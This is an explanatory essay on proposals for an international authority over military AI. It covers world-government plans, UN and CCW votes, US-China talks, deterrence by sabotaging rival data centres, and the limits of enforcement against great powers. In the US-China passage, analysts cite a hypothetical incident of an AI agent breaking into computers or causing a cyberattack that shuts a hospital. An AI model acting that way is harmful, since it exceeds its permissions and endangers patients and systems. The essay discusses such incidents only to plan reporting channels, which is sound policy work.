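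Clark and Sohn's plan limited the world body's subject matter but hardly limited its power. Baratta explains in *The Clark-Sohn Plan* that all national armed forces would be disbanded over ten years, leaving a World Peace Force as the only armed force. The world's people would elect the General Assembly. The Security Council and its veto would be abolished, and world courts could try individuals, including heads of government.

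A group led by Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago, had taken the opposite view ten years earlier. Their *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) declared that "peace and justice stand or fall together". If injustice causes wars, a government that may deal only with weapons will always act too late. They therefore also gave their proposed world government powers over matters such as taxes, trade and migration.

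Clark and Sohn's own plan partly supports this objection. They added a World Equity Tribunal to recommend solutions to political disputes that ordinary courts could not settle, such as the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians. If four-fifths of the General Assembly agreed, the recommendation would bind the parties. An authority meant only to prevent war could thus have decided who governed a territory. Clark and Sohn also made the Charter easier to amend, "so that its powers could grow", in Baratta's words.

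A similar disagreement could arise over AI. If states build AI weapons mainly because they fear a rival's lead in civil technology, inspecting the weapons will not remove the reason for building them. But an authority with power over that technology would need far more from its members than most states have been willing to give. In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for complete disarmament, including an international organisation whose inspections no state could veto, but they never created the organisation.

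## Would the leading military powers accept it?

Limiting the authority to weapons work would spare most banks and hospitals from inspection, but it would send inspectors to the places that governments guard most closely. A government that might let outsiders test a company's chatbot would be far more reluctant to show them how its air force picks targets, or how badly its software lags behind a rival's. States have already acted on this preference by leaving defence out of the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and the UN's scientific panel on AI.

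Even a great power that agrees to inspections may keep a way to refuse them. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection. But the 1998 law that implements the convention in the United States lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Nobody knows how a dispute over these rules would end, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

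Great powers have opened secret sites when they got the same access in return. Under New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. They stopped the visits in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, but by then each side's inspectors had been counting warheads on the other's missiles for nine years. The objection is therefore serious but not decisive, and much depends on what a state gets in return.

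### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have discussed military AI in several forums since 2024. None of these discussions has created an inspectorate.

| Decision | United States | China | Russia | What it created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/239 on military AI, December 2024 (159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining) | For | Did not oppose | Against | A report on states' views |
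| Resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons, December 2025 (164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining) | Against | Abstained | Against | A call to finish drafting elements of an instrument |
| Resolution 80/58 on military AI, December 2025 (167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining) | Against | Did not oppose | Against | Three days of informal talks |
| Summit on responsible military AI, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | 20 voluntary principles |
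| Review conference on conventional weapons, November 2026 (by consensus) | Opposed talks on a binding treaty | Joined the consensus | Opposed talks on a binding treaty | Two years to write an instrument |

Resolution 79/239 asked the UN Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. According to Bruun and colleagues, only 31 states replied, while 73 had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons. Many of the 31 wanted rules based on how armed forces use AI rather than on the technology itself. Such rules set a limit by purpose, which would be the hardest kind for inspectors to apply. The Secretary-General's report, published in June 2025, recommended a dedicated process on military AI and urged nuclear-armed states to agree that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons.

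The General Assembly responded with resolution 80/58, which scheduled informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. States could discuss the report there with companies, academics and campaigners, but the resolution did not provide for negotiations. Even so, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it.

The February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, was the third in a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the principles, which include human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command. The principles also encourage states to share information about their national oversight, but only where this is consistent with national security. China had signed the first summit's call to action in 2023, and the United States had signed both earlier texts. Both countries declined to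 sign the 2026 document, even though it was not binding.

### Two more years for autonomous weapons

The November conference to review the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons offered the best chance of a binding rule. The convention's protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that, before the conference opened, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons but had not decided whether it should be binding.

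Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus among 128 parties, so one objection was enough to block the proposal. Russian objections to the procedure had already forced organisers to cancel some formal sessions, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom.

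The delegates reached a compromise before dawn on 21 November. The experts now have two years to write an instrument and recommend its legal form. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said that states will first write the text and then decide whether all, some or none of it binds them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. The compromise is more than the talks had produced in a decade, but much less than 163 states had asked for a month earlier when, in a General Assembly committee, they supported a call for negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

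The experts have already spent long sessions debating what the rules should cover. Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal", while most other states feared it would exclude weapons that injure people or destroy property without killing anyone. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select *and* attack targets, partly to keep guided missiles out. Bruun and colleagues trace these disagreements to states' interests in how broad the rules should be. Negotiators of an authority over all military-relevant AI would face the same dispute over a far larger subject.

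### Washington, Beijing and Moscow

The United States opposes any global regulator, as Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026. A week later he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his term for advanced AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary deal in which companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The government evidently accepts that outsiders may check AI companies, but the accord has no legal force and gives other countries no right to check them.

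China supports global governance of AI, mainly in civil uses. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries gain access to AI. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman says that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. China can take these positions without opening its military to outsiders. Its abstention on autonomous weapons and its refusal to sign the last two summit texts suggest that it would be cautious about an authority over military AI.

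Russia has been the most consistent opponent. It has long argued that the existing law of war is enough, and it voted against all three resolutions in the table. Its interests depend on what the authority would control. Russia has no leading frontier model, so a cap on very large training runs would do little to constrain it, but a limit on AI in drones would affect weapons it could use in Ukraine. The United States could lose more from the training cap than from the drone limit, because American companies lead in frontier models.

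### The US-China dialogue

The most promising talks between the two leading AI powers began among trade officials. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first AI dialogue was part of a round of economic consultations in September 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the next meeting was due by November. According to InfoCom, the White House did not explain when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose.

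In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely incident could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution mentions an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo points out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Such incidents and reporting rules concern civilian companies at least as much as armies, so an authority that grew out of this channel would probably start with the kind of AI that a purely military remit leaves out.

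In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is easier than exchanging inspectors, because neither side has to show the other a model.

Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and Xinhua's account, in which Xi asked only that the two countries prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". Trump said he favoured at least minimal safeguards.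 When reporters asked what those were, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from an AI's list would also count as "involved". Without definitions of involvement and of a major action, inspectors would have no standard to check against, even if both countries let them in.

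The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that nuclear war must never be fought. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies also took effect that day. Bessent saw no conflict between the military understanding and the contest over chips. In 聯合新聞網's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, a Taiwanese report of his interview, he calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States and China set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網.

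### Possible routes to an agreement

The United States and China could agree on rules first and then invite others to join, as Scher and colleagues propose. This approach worked in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. More than 100 countries later joined them, but France and China refused and kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Starting with two countries avoids the need for 128 to agree, but both must want an agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows, according to VOA.

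The other countries could instead start without the great powers. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs left the UN's consensus talks and wrote their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. Each treaty has more than 100 members, but the United States, China and Russia have joined neither. A similar treaty might make some AI weapons disreputable, but it would be a weak basis for an inspectorate because the inspectors could not visit the three armies that matter most.

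Under reciprocal limits, each power would accept what its rivals accept, but it is difficult to decide what counts as equal. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China has more than 600 nuclear warheads and the United States and Russia more than 5,000 each. China wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts any limit. If all three halved their arsenals, the United States would still have over eight times as many warheads as China. An equal ceiling would close the gap, so the country with more weapons tends to dislike it.

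The same dispute would arise over AI, where the United States leads and intends to stay ahead. China would probably refuse a freeze because it would preserve the American lead, and the United States would probably refuse an equal cap on computing power because it would let China catch up. Negotiators would also have no unit as simple as a warhead to count, since two armies with the same number of chips may have very different software. Reciprocity is easier with a ban on a particular act, such as letting AI launch a nuclear weapon, because both sides give up the same thing whatever they own.

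Exempting existing arsenals would make an agreement easier for the leading powers to accept. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted the arsenals of five nuclear states in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. India never joined, largely because it considered the bargain discriminatory, and later built its own bomb. An exemption would also be harder to apply to software. An army could install a new model in an exempt drone and claim it was still the same drone. If the treaty allowed updates, the exemption would eventually cover almost everything, but without updates armies would have to leave known faults in their weapons, which would endanger civilians too.

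A final route is to offer civil benefits in exchange for restraint, as Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme did. Countries that gave up certain kinds of military AI could receive chips, access to strong models and help with using them in hospitals and schools. This could attract many countries that have no frontier developer, but it offers much less to the United States, which already has the technology. China might once have given up a good deal for better chips, but Bessent said it was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s because it wanted to build its own chips. It would probably want more in return now that its own industry has improved.

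A bilateral ban on a few specific acts seems the most likely of these routes to succeed. But a promise about nuclear launches would not need a permanent authority, and neither government has offered to let inspectors verify such a promise.

### Deterrence without an authority

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival powers can restrain one another by threatening sabotage, which would not require an international authority. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, when the paper came out.

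Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers already deter one another from using superintelligence to gain dominance. If one state seemed close to building a system that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals would first spy on the project. They could then have hackers or insiders secretly sabotage the training and, if that failed, openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort, they might bomb the data centre. Because large data centres are hard to hide and defend, every government should expect a bid for dominance to fail and therefore not make one. Hendrycks and colleagues combine this deterrence with controls to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists.

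The plan has an advantage over a treaty because it doesn't require anyone's consent. It also makes the purpose of a model's owner less important, because a rival that fears what the model can do will not wait to find out whether an army ordered it.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that governments could see how close a rival has come. Governments that underestimate a rival's progress act too late, and those that overestimate it may attack a harmless project and start a war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, a policy institute, also question the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a government that sabotages a rival's AI project has to strike first, based on an intelligence estimate, and the rival may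 have nuclear weapons.

Defenders can rightly reply that governments have always practised deterrence with poor information and might start with sabotage far milder than bombing. But mild sabotage may only delay a project, because developers keep copies of their models and can move the work to another data centre. The attacker might therefore have to attack repeatedly.

Deterrence also faces the problem of separating civil from military AI. The most advanced data centres mostly belong to companies, and an attack on one could cut off the hospitals and banks that use it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states would need to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services, and suggest inspections to help. So states relying on deterrence would still want some of the information an authority could provide. Deterrence would also be of little use against smaller dangers, such as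 a badly tested drone, because no state would risk a war over one.

### Enforcing a finding against a great power

Inspectors could report violations by the United States, China or Russia, but no international body could force these countries to stop. Each can veto penalties in the UN Security Council. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted illegally by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels. Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

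A great power can also end an investigation that embarrasses it. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea and had been investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own team to continue the work. An AI authority with its own treaty and budget could survive such a veto, but it still could not impose sanctions unless the great powers gave up their veto over them, which they failed to agree to do in 1946.

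Treaty members can impose smaller penalties themselves. In November 2023, Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council. The defeat reduced its influence over the inspectors but did not oblige it to do anything. Members of an AI treaty could take away a state's vote or its access to shared research. That might deter a minor breach but would be unlikely to deter a bid for military dominance.

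When a great power breaks an arms control agreement, the usual penalty is that the other side stops complying too. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Russia denied. After five years of argument the United States left the treaty, and both countries were free to build the missiles. An authority's inspectors could improve on this mainly by giving other governments evidence they trust, early enough for them to respond together, and would leave most of the enforcement to those governments.

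The strongest response short of war would probably be to cut off supplies. Chips give other countries some power, because so few companies make the best ones or the machines that produce them. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China for its own reasons, so the threat of another ban would deter China less. A ban on sales to the United States would require the Netherlands and Taiwan to act against a country they depend on for their defence. Western governments banned chip exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but investigators kept finding Western chips in Russian missiles. A ban that worked would cut off a country's hospitals and software companies as well as its army, even if the treaty had kept inspectors out of the hospitals and companies.
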